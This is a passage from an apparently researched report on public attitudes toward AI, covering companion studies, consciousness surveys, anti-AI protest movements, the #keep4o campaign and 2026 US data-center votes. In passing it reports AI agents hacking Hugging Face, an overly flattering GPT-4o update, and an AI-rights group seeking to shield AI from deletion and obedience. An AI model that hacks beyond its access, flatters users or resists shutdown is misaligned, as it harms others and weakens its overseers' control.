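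People's feelings for an AI companion may partly carry over to other chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 110 users of AI companions talked once a week to a chatbot with no particular personality. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. If this pattern is general, some users might accept a replacement for a withdrawn chatbot fairly quickly. But the participants still had their own companions, so the study provides little evidence about how people react to losing one.

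The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 people replied to the follow-up, and 108 of them, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots. Among all 1,182, the share who quit could be anywhere from 9% (if everyone who did not reply was still using chatbots) to 72% (if none were). The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing people, but no adjustment can show whether the most attached users or the most bored ones stopped answering.

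### Surveys on AI consciousness

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the main repeated survey of Americans' moral regard for AI. Bullock and colleagues used its data in their study of support for slowing AI. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report its first three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. Moral concern for AI was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and it had risen further by 2023.

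In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 20% of Americans thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good or bad feelings, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. Most (71%) thought AI systems would deserve respect if they became sentient, but only 38% favoured legal rights for sentient AI systems.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that by late 2024, 17% of respondents thought that sentient AI existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. Among people with an opinion, support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The Sentience Institute also published a figure of 69% for 2023, probably from the other survey that year, so a rise of a few points is weak evidence of a change in opinion. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another survey wave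 in 2025 but doesn't give its results.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a second survey, from May 2024, of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents estimated the chance that AI systems have "subjective experience", defined as experiencing the world from a point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The public's median estimates were 5% that AI systems already had it, 30% that they would by 2034 and 60% that they would by 2100. The researchers' median estimates were 1%, 25% and 70%.

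The average estimates for the present were higher, at 16% for the public and 12% for researchers, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely that AI was already conscious. The typical member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 10% for the typical researcher.

On policy the public was more cautious, as these shares of people agreeing show:

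| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |
| It should have computing rights, such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |

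Only 31% of the public wanted governments to ban such systems, while 41% opposed a ban. About six months later, the AIMS survey found 66% support for a ban. The AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion, but even among people who took a side in the earlier survey, support was only 43%. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. A question about "sentient AI" may make people think of a film robot, while a long definition that mentions seeing and hearing sounds less alarming.

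Both groups in that survey were more willing to assign duties to conscious AI than to grant it freedoms. Strong majorities thought it should be honest and be accountable for its actions, but voting and citizenship were among the least popular proposals. People were divided over whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting it was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

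### Whether liking leads to moral regard

The British trial provides the best evidence that liking an AI is separate from believing it is conscious. Liking peaked at moderate friendliness, but belief in AI consciousness kept rising with friendliness, even at the level people found off-putting.

Groups with more experience of AI can also show less moral concern for it. Pauketat and colleagues put the 2024 AIMS questions to a nationally representative sample and to Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Prolific group was much more likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% compared with 29%), but less likely to think that sentient AI already existed (11% compared with 17%), and it showed less moral concern for AI. Within each group, people with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern, so something else about Prolific users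 must explain the difference. The British trial also recruited through Prolific, so British people in general may be more inclined to think AI is conscious than its participants were. This matters little for comparisons between the trial's randomly assigned groups.

People can also change their view of an AI's mind without using the AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that watching less than five minutes of video changed the mental capacities people attributed to these models. Advertising for companion apps might therefore influence beliefs about AI consciousness among people who never download one.

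The link between believing an AI is conscious and wanting it protected is mostly hypothetical so far. Survey respondents are asked how they would treat a conscious AI if one existed, and most don't think one does. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, people typically wanted to be about two-thirds sure that an AI had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. Someone who now puts the chance at 5% would still be far below that threshold after a 5-point increase.

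Support for a ban on sentient AI is also an ambiguous sign of moral regard, since some supporters may want to spare machines from suffering while others may fear that a machine with feelings would be more dangerous. None of these studies followed people from liking a chatbot to thinking it conscious to supporting a law. The British trial comes closest, but its reported results do not cover what protections people wanted.

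### Whether AI consciousness will divide society

The researchers Lucius Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch predict that people will disagree deeply about whether AI systems are conscious and what humans would owe them. They base this largely on a comparison with animals. Most people readily accept that dogs have feelings but give much less thought to the feelings of pigs, although the evidence for pigs is about as good. People live with dogs and see them look sad when left behind, but they rarely see pigs, and taking pigs' feelings seriously would make eating pork less enjoyable.

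AI could produce the same split. People who talk every night with a companion may become sure that it feels something, and the companion may tell them so. A company that runs millions of copies of a model to process invoices would lose money if it had to treat those copies well, so it has a strong reason to dismiss the idea that they feel anything. Scientists may be unable to settle the matter, since a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. In that case each side can keep its view indefinitely. People worried about AI safety may also oppose rights for AI, because such rights could make it harder to retrain a model or shut it down.

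But the history of animal welfare supports a forecast of indifference at least as well. Many people say that farm animals' suffering matters, but few change how they shop or vote because of it. The surveys also suggest indifference, since support for protecting AI is weaker than support for protecting animals, and over a third of Americans were unsure whether sentient AI exists. People can disagree about an issue for decades without fighting over it. They might eventually give AI companions the status of pets while treating AI systems that process invoices more like farm animals.

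People could also come to agree broadly, most likely that AI systems are not conscious. Most already doubt that current systems are, and AI researchers and the public have made similar forecasts about AI consciousness. Companies can train chatbots to deny having feelings, and states that bar AI from legal personhood could reinforce the view before many voters have thought about the question. But a rival company could undermine this agreement by selling a chatbot that claims to have feelings, which might be more popular.

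A negotiated compromise has some precedent. In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government that found strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and crabs, and Parliament added such animals to its animal welfare law the next year. The law requires officials to consider their welfare but did not ban boiling lobsters alive. It therefore imposed little burden, which is probably one reason it passed easily. Birch has proposed that panels of ordinary citizens decide what precautions are reasonable when experts can't agree. People's willingness to give an AI some consideration without being certain makes similarly undemanding precautions possible. But they would be harder to enforce than the 14-day limit on embryo research, since nobody knows how to test whether an AI is suffering.

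A bitter division seems to require the most assumptions of these outcomes. People would have to care enough about AI consciousness to act, and probably sort themselves into organised camps. Surveys so far show plenty of disagreement but little sign of either. That could change quickly if a political party took up the question, since the parties' voters have already swapped places on confidence in AI.

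### From four weeks to ten years

Extending the trends from the British trial gives absurd results. If separation distress kept rising by 2 points a week from the mid-40s, it would reach the top of the scale in about seven months. If the warm versions kept losing their lead at the same rate, people would find the cold ones more engaging by the seventh week. The second result is conceivable, but the trial ended too early to test it.

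The trial also held fixed most of what would change over a decade. Participants could not switch to an AI they preferred, and the AI stayed the same throughout. Outside a trial, people stop using chatbots that bore them, companies adjust a chatbot's manner to keep users, and the models get better at conversation. By 2035, a user may have spent years with a system that remembers events such as their divorce. In the trial, memory made little difference to attachment, but the AI had at most a month of conversations to remember.

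Even if the effect on beliefs lasted, it might be hard to see in national polls. Suppose a quarter of adults regularly talked to a warm AI, and this permanently raised their belief in AI consciousness by an average of 5 points. The national average would rise by little more than 1 point, which a survey of 1,000 people could not reliably detect. The 5-point rise could come from all of these users moving by 5 points, or from one in twenty going from complete disbelief to complete conviction. The political effect could be larger in the second case.

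A month is long enough to show that an AI's manner can change how people see it, but not to show whether such effects build up over years. That question matters most for people who grow up with chatbots. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, but their own trial included only adults.

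## Organised movements against and for AI

Fear of AI and attachment to it have more political effect when people organise. Most grievances never lead to a movement. To explain why some do, sociologists usually look for five things: a widely shared grievance, resources such as money and staff, networks through which people recruit one another, a moment when those in power might give way, and a target able to grant the demand.

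John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that movements depend more on resources than on grievances, which are too common to explain much. Personal networks seem to matter most when joining is risky. Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, during which opponents murdered three civil rights workers. Applicants who went were about as committed to the cause as those who withdrew, but they had more ties to other activists. Widespread concern about AI is therefore a poor guide to how many people will spend time protesting against it, let alone risk arrest.

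### PauseAI and Pull the Plug

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause development of the most capable AI systems until developers can make them safe. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. Its resources are small. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run and warns that its funding would run out at the end of June 2026. The branch still held its largest march that November, so either it found more money or the march required little.

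PauseAI's members mostly lobby politicians and hold legal protests. In August 2025 the British branch published an open letter in which over 60 politicians criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence for this is that the access came after it.

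Pull the Plug is newer and more confrontational. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started it around the beginning of 2026, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. It has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. Its *About Us* page describes the group as neither anti-technology nor anti-AI.

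Its members disrupt events. In autumn 2026 two of them unfurled a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, while a third filmed. Another member stood on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram, though the group has about 300 members.

### Turnout and sign-ups

On February 28, 2026, the two groups organised a joint march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Transformer also estimated 300 at the peak, but Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen.

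PauseAI UK marched again on November 21. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put turnout at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds". On December 5, Pull the Plug led a separate march towards Downing Street. Anews reported that hundreds took part and said Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported it.

*One year of PauseAI UK* reported that attendance at the branch's protests had doubled about every seven months. Attendance would have doubled every five months if it grew from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, or about every nine months if the November march drew 600. The branch imagines that a march of a million people could one day force a prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. Attendance would reach a million in a little over four years from 1,000 at the faster rate, or in about eight years from 600 at the slower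 rate. Few movements grow exponentially for that long, because the easiest people to recruit join first.

Sign-ups rose much faster than turnout. According to the Guardian report, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI received 681 sign-ups that week, about 14 times the rate before the hack.

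A researcher's warning therefore seems to have recruited more people than a real security failure. This fits the claim by Kasperson and colleagues that reactions depend on what an event appears to reveal about future danger. But PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the warning, and the protests alone could have brought in volunteers. The report doesn't give the number still active a month later. As the threshold models showed, participation can surge without many people changing their minds.

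News coverage gives a distorted picture of these movements because it favours groups that stage events. Studies of demonstrations in Washington have found that newspapers and television ignored most of them and mainly covered the largest. A group with 300 members and a good video can get more attention than a union that spends months negotiating over AI. Some countries have hardly any organised opposition to cover. In Croatia, Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* found no protests against AI, only small outbursts such as hundreds of complaints about an AI-generated poster for a science fiction convention.

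### Data centers, unions, churches and courts

Local campaigns against data centers have a clearer target than PauseAI does, since no single official can grant a worldwide pause. Action to Protect Rural Scotland is a century-old charity that usually defends the countryside from building. Its list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centers in Scotland. The list is several times larger than the turnout at any of the London marches, though joining a list takes less effort than marching. The charity's supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests.

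*Pause before you leap* (2026), in the Indian magazine Shaastra, describes opponents of data centers as the loudest voices against AI so far. In the United States, the research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 local groups opposing data centers in 24 states by March 2025.

Unions also have the power to strike. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their contract now prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI or from crediting it as a writer. Freelance illustrators share the writers' grievance but have no such power, because a client can hire someone else or use an image generator. Some joined the February march in London, including one who had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything".

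Religious and conservative critics already have large networks. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to protecting human dignity in the age of AI, and the Catholic Church can spread that message through parishes and schools that no AI campaign could afford to build. In October 2025 the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed. But signing a statement takes little effort, and the signatories did not have to agree on what else to do about AI.

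Opponents of AI who have lawyers and money can sue without mass support. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The main such law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that the staff time an organisation spends responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss, which may help the nonprofits. But a judge might well hesitate to use a consumer protection law to halt development across a whole industry. Even if the suit fails, it may bring out internal documents or keep the companies' warnings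 in the news.

### Whether the opponents can stay allied

People joined the February march for very different reasons. Transformer met people worried about extinction, creative work, water use and corporate power. One musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a ban. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, and who considers worries about its water use "dumb". Water use may have been another marcher's main reason for coming.

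Protesters have also taken up other causes. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters chanting against robot wars and surveillance. No Azure for Apartheid, one of the groups in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, campaigns against Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military. These causes don't necessarily share supporters, since people who want AI paused because it might escape control may have no view on Israel.

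Groups can march together without agreeing on why, but they also need demands that each of them wants. This is a rough judgement of how far four possible measures would meet four of their grievances:

| Measure | Extinction | Jobs | Power bills | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International pause on more capable models | Yes, if enforced | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ban on a local data center | Hardly | No | Yes, locally | No |
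| Payment for training data | No | For some artists | No | Yes |
| Limits on replacing staff with AI | Hardly | Yes | No | No |

No measure satisfies everyone in the coalition, so governments and companies can divide it by meeting one demand. If a developer promised to build its own power plant and lower a town's electricity bills, residents who had opposed the data center because of their bills could drop out, although the models trained there would be just as dangerous. Something similar happened with copyright in 2024, when News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI while The New York Times was suing the company.

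A pause is still a better common demand than it first appears. Existing models would stay in use, so illustrators and office workers would go on losing work to them, but a pause would stop the threat to jobs from growing, probably slow the construction of data centers, and give unions and legislators time to negotiate over the rest. *One year of PauseAI UK* presents fear for jobs as a way to reach people who find extinction hard to imagine. This agrees with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst.

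Pull the Plug avoids the problem by demanding a citizens' assembly rather than a particular policy. A musician, a climate campaigner and someone who fears human extinction can all support an assembly if each expects to win the argument there. They can't all win, so the assembly may only postpone their disagreement. It might also favour cheaper AI and more of it.

Shared networks make the alliance easier to maintain. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) directed its readers to both Pull the Plug and PauseAI. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. But drawing more on left-wing networks may make it harder for the movement to attract conservatives, who in the United States have recently become more confident in AI. PauseAI tries to stay nonpartisan for this reason.

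### What disruption does to support

The opponents also disagree about tactics. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, so they founded StopAI. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) describes meeting Elliot Callender, 22, on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, but notes that few people in the AI safety movement seem as open to drastic measures as their warnings might suggest.

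They may still believe their own warnings despite that gap. Someone who expects extinction but thinks road blockades lose votes has good reason to avoid them. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that direct action of this kind is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray their critics as criminals.

Research on other movements supports Fournes only in part. Experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that people identified less with protesters who blocked traffic or damaged property, and supported their causes less. But a British panel study questioned about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate climate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop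 Oil. The researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. They found no sign that the blockades had reduced support for climate policy.

Violence seems to be worse for a movement. Omar Wasow compared American counties by their exposure to 1960s protests and found that nonviolent protests by Black activists moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. These results concern a different cause and country from most of the AI protests above, and similar studies of AI protest are hard to find.

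PauseAI can benefit from a radical flank only if the public can tell the groups apart, which may be difficult when their names are as similar as PauseAI and StopAI. After an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described both groups as facing questions. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune that it is easy but mistaken to confuse people who want a pause with those who would destroy technology by force. Also in April, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data center.

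Lubrano expects anti-AI violence to become more common if governments ignore demands for accountability. A peaceful movement with some successes might therefore reduce the danger by giving frightened people something else to do. But one critic told Fortune that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Both effects are possible, in different people. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who thinks AI could cause extinction within two years and cries about it a few times a week. Rehman suspended a degree at the University of Leicester to write about AI safety, hand out leaflets and help PauseAI organise protests.

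### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented movement in favour of AI defended a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024 and was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it without warning. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonies under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A few days later, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

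The reversal was only partial. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. Protest posts peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

OpenAI stated in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users could not choose it, so this understates how many liked it. Even 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week would be about 800,000. Losing that many customers would matter less to OpenAI than losing that many voters would to a politician, at least if many of them lived in one country and cared enough to vote on the issue.

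Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest through 1,482 English posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most of the remaining posts did neither, so grief was only part of the campaign.

Lai also asked why some users responded to a private loss by demanding rights. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing choice. Posts with coercive terms were no more likely than others to express grief. This suggests that giving users notice and some choice might reduce protest without making them less attached. But the 52% represents only 16 of 31 posts, and people who already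 tend to talk about rights may also be more likely to say that a company forced something on them.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted 57,419 posts in 38 languages by their main theme:

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
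| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Petitions and other collective action | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could have up to two reasons. The 37% is not comparable with Lai's 27% because it covers only posts that gave an explicit reason.

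Few posts discussed moving to another model, which seems to contradict the idea that users would soon accept a replacement. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so another model would be a different person. But people who had happily switched to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so both studies would have missed them.

The studies also describe a small group of vocal people. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and those in the larger collection from 6,270 accounts, which posted an average of ten times each. Neither study can show what a typical user of GPT-4o thought. They also don't clearly separate attachment from moral regard. Many people wrote of the model's "soul" or "death", but some may have been describing their own loss without believing that GPT-4o had interests.

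Even so, the campaign matters for alignment measures because users were defending some of the qualities that OpenAI was trying to change. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made it too flattering, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A regulator that orders a company to make its chatbot less flattering might therefore meet a similar protest. The campaign worked best when users were surprised and the company could restore the model within days. It failed after OpenAI had spent months moving people to newer models and had given two weeks' notice.

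### AI rights, accelerationists and paid campaigns

Groups that campaign for AI systems' interests are much smaller. In 2025, the United Foundation of AI Rights said it was led by three humans and seven AIs, and it wanted to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience. Taken literally, those demands would rule out some of the retraining and shutdown that alignment measures require. Other organisations, such as Eleos AI Research, advise companies and study whether AI systems could have welfare, but don't try to recruit a mass membership.

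Some demands on behalf of AI would be easy for developers to meet. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the underlying files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A company can keep these files and still withdraw a model from use, so preserving them doesn't interfere with safety. It would also do little for users who miss talking to a withdrawn model.

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster. They are often investors or engineers, and many adopted the label "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, after it appeared online in 2022. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published a manifesto arguing that slowing AI would cost lives. Accelerationists have money and access to politicians, but they have not organised marches or built a large dues-paying membership. Ordinary users also have little reason to share their grievance, since regulation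 has so far taken very little away from those users.

The AI industry's political spending can change opinions through advertising, but it isn't evidence of popular support. Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to a super PAC funded by AI investors, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025, enough to fund PauseAI UK for about 75 years at its current costs. The same caution applies to opponents, because Pull the Plug and several other campaigns against rapid AI development also depend on people in the technology industry. The marchers' unpaid time is better evidence of support than either side's budget.

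Companies can also mobilise their customers to lobby for them. In 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed New Yorkers how long they would wait for a car if the city limited Uber's growth, and the city shelved the plan for three years. In March 2024, TikTok prompted users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. So many called that some offices turned off their phones, but the House passed the bill by 352 to 65 within a week. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could send such a message in a day. Legislators might listen, or they might see the campaign as proof that the company has too much power.

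### How likely a lasting movement is on each side

Opponents of AI already have most of what a movement needs. Concern about AI is widespread, incidents keep bringing in recruits, and data centers give people something nearby to oppose. Unions, churches and environmental groups can supply networks and staff. A loose opposition of many local and occupational campaigns will therefore probably last for years, whatever happens to PauseAI.

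A mass movement to pause AI over extinction risk is less likely, although more plausible than in 2025. A turnout of about 1,000 is tiny for London, where police estimated that 750,000 people marched against the Iraq war in February 2003 without stopping it. PauseAI's funding is also fragile, and meeting its demand would require rival governments to cooperate. A serious AI disaster could change this quickly. If AI progress slowed, or several years of warnings passed without great harm, many of the volunteers who joined after alarming news would probably leave.

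Supporters of AI can recruit from a much larger group than its opponents can, but most chatbot users have no reason to organise while the products keep improving. When a company or government takes a product away, those who depend on it can protest within hours. They may then accept a substitute or give up, as most of the GPT-4o campaign's participants seem to have done by spring 2026. A lasting movement would need people to care about AI systems in general, but so far the strongest feelings have been for a particular model or companion. This could change if people keep the same companion for ten years and a law threatens all such companions.

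## AI as an issue in the 2026 United States elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected all of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Some towns and counties also voted directly on data centers. These elections give some evidence of how much people's stated opinions of AI affect their votes, though only in one country and in a year when inflation and President Trump dominated the campaign.

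### Local votes on data centers

The side against data centers won 40 of 41 local contests, as Bonatesta reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They rejected 13 that would have supported or helped data centers, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, only declined to require a review of data centers and certain other developments.

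Ohio held 21 of the 41 data center contests and Illinois held seven (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Four of Ohio's contests were in the city of Wilmington, where residents voted separately on four zoning changes. About 80% rejected each one (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, 2026).

Some measures were only advisory. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the whole year, 29 of them binding. More reached the ballot later. If the proportion stayed the same, about 31 of the 41 measures in November were binding.

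Even a binding ban may not stop a project that has already started. Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, but city officials do not know whether the ban affects one that a developer is building there for Meta. In nearby Urbana, a developer had already sued over earlier restrictions. It has offered the city $50 million to settle, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the lawsuit, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

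Voters often opposed data centers by very large margins, even where developers spent money campaigning. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban large data centers. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) describes a campaign against the ban, partly funded by the developer Prologis, that used advertisements, yard signs and canvassers. The city had also said that data centers would provide millions of dollars for local schools and pay for cheaper YMCA memberships and a year without the city's general property tax.

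But these places are not a fair sample of American towns, because most voted only after residents organised a petition. Citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures on Byrne's list. In Van Wert, Ohio, opponents of a planned $10 billion data center got only 255 of the 323 valid signatures they needed, so there was no vote, as Truxell reports in *Various local issues, one local race to be on fall ballot* (2026). Opposition was nonetheless common in Ohio. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

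Republican and Democratic areas voted much alike, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes. Trenton's result is hard to explain without Republican votes. Trump won about 62% of the vote in the surrounding county in 2024. An analysis by the pollster J.L. Partners, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026), found that 35% of Trump's 2024 voters and 22% of Kamala Harris's did not vote in 2026. If Trenton voted like the county in 2024 and its 2026 turnout followed the national pattern, Trump voters made up about 58% of those who voted on the ban. Even if every other voter supported the ban, about 65% of these Trump voters must have supported it too.

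Piqua's voters also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved the Meta project a year earlier. This is the clearest case of politicians losing office because voters opposed a data center. However, the commission had used an emergency vote to skip the usual three readings, and one commissioner who had opposed the project blamed the recall on officials' contempt for residents who came to speak. Some voters may have been angrier about how officials handled the approval than about the data center itself.

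### Politicians who moved before the vote

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. At a June 10 rally about property tax, Abbott began by opposing data centers in rural Texas neighbourhoods, according to an interviewer in CBS News' *New polling on data centers*. An August poll of 1,200 Texas voters found that 57% opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one.

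Both governors may have been anticipating what voters would do. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in several states, concluded this at the webinar Mills describes, but he had not seen either governor's private polling. Politicians had little to gain from supporting local data centers. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who did so and 8% liked them. Even among people who planned to vote Republican, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them.

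Abbott lost and Shapiro won, but these results do not show whether changing position helped either candidate. Abbott might have lost by more if he had kept praising data centers.

Post-election polls can understate an issue's importance if politicians adapt to public opinion early enough. For example, if both candidates for governor oppose data centers near farms, a farmer who cares about little else can't choose between them on that issue, and will truthfully tell a pollster that something else decided the vote.

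Politicians can also change position without committing to much. Amy Acton, a Democrat, was elected governor of Ohio after promising a "conditional" moratorium on new data centers. In WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026), an organiser of Conserve Ohio, which wants the state constitution to ban large ones, called her promise "political doublespeak".

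### How AI can matter to 1% of voters and to most of them

Pollsters disagreed widely about how much AI mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a webinar that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

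The main reason is that they asked different questions. The CBS figure comes from a survey of over 100,000 voters that the research firm SSRS ran for seven news organisations. It asked about several issues, and voters could call as many of them as they liked a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. About nine in ten said this about the cost of living, and about as many said it about government corruption. Only about a quarter called AI "crucial", according to Siewert's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*. Because the Associated Press, CBS and NBC all used this survey, their exit poll results do not confirm one another.

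The same survey also asked voters to pick their single most important issue. According to Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026), 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, leaving 15% for everything else. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal also had people choose one answer from a list. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

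| Source | What voters said about AI or data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, exit poll | A major factor | Over half |
| Pew Research Center, before the election | Very important to their vote | 44% |
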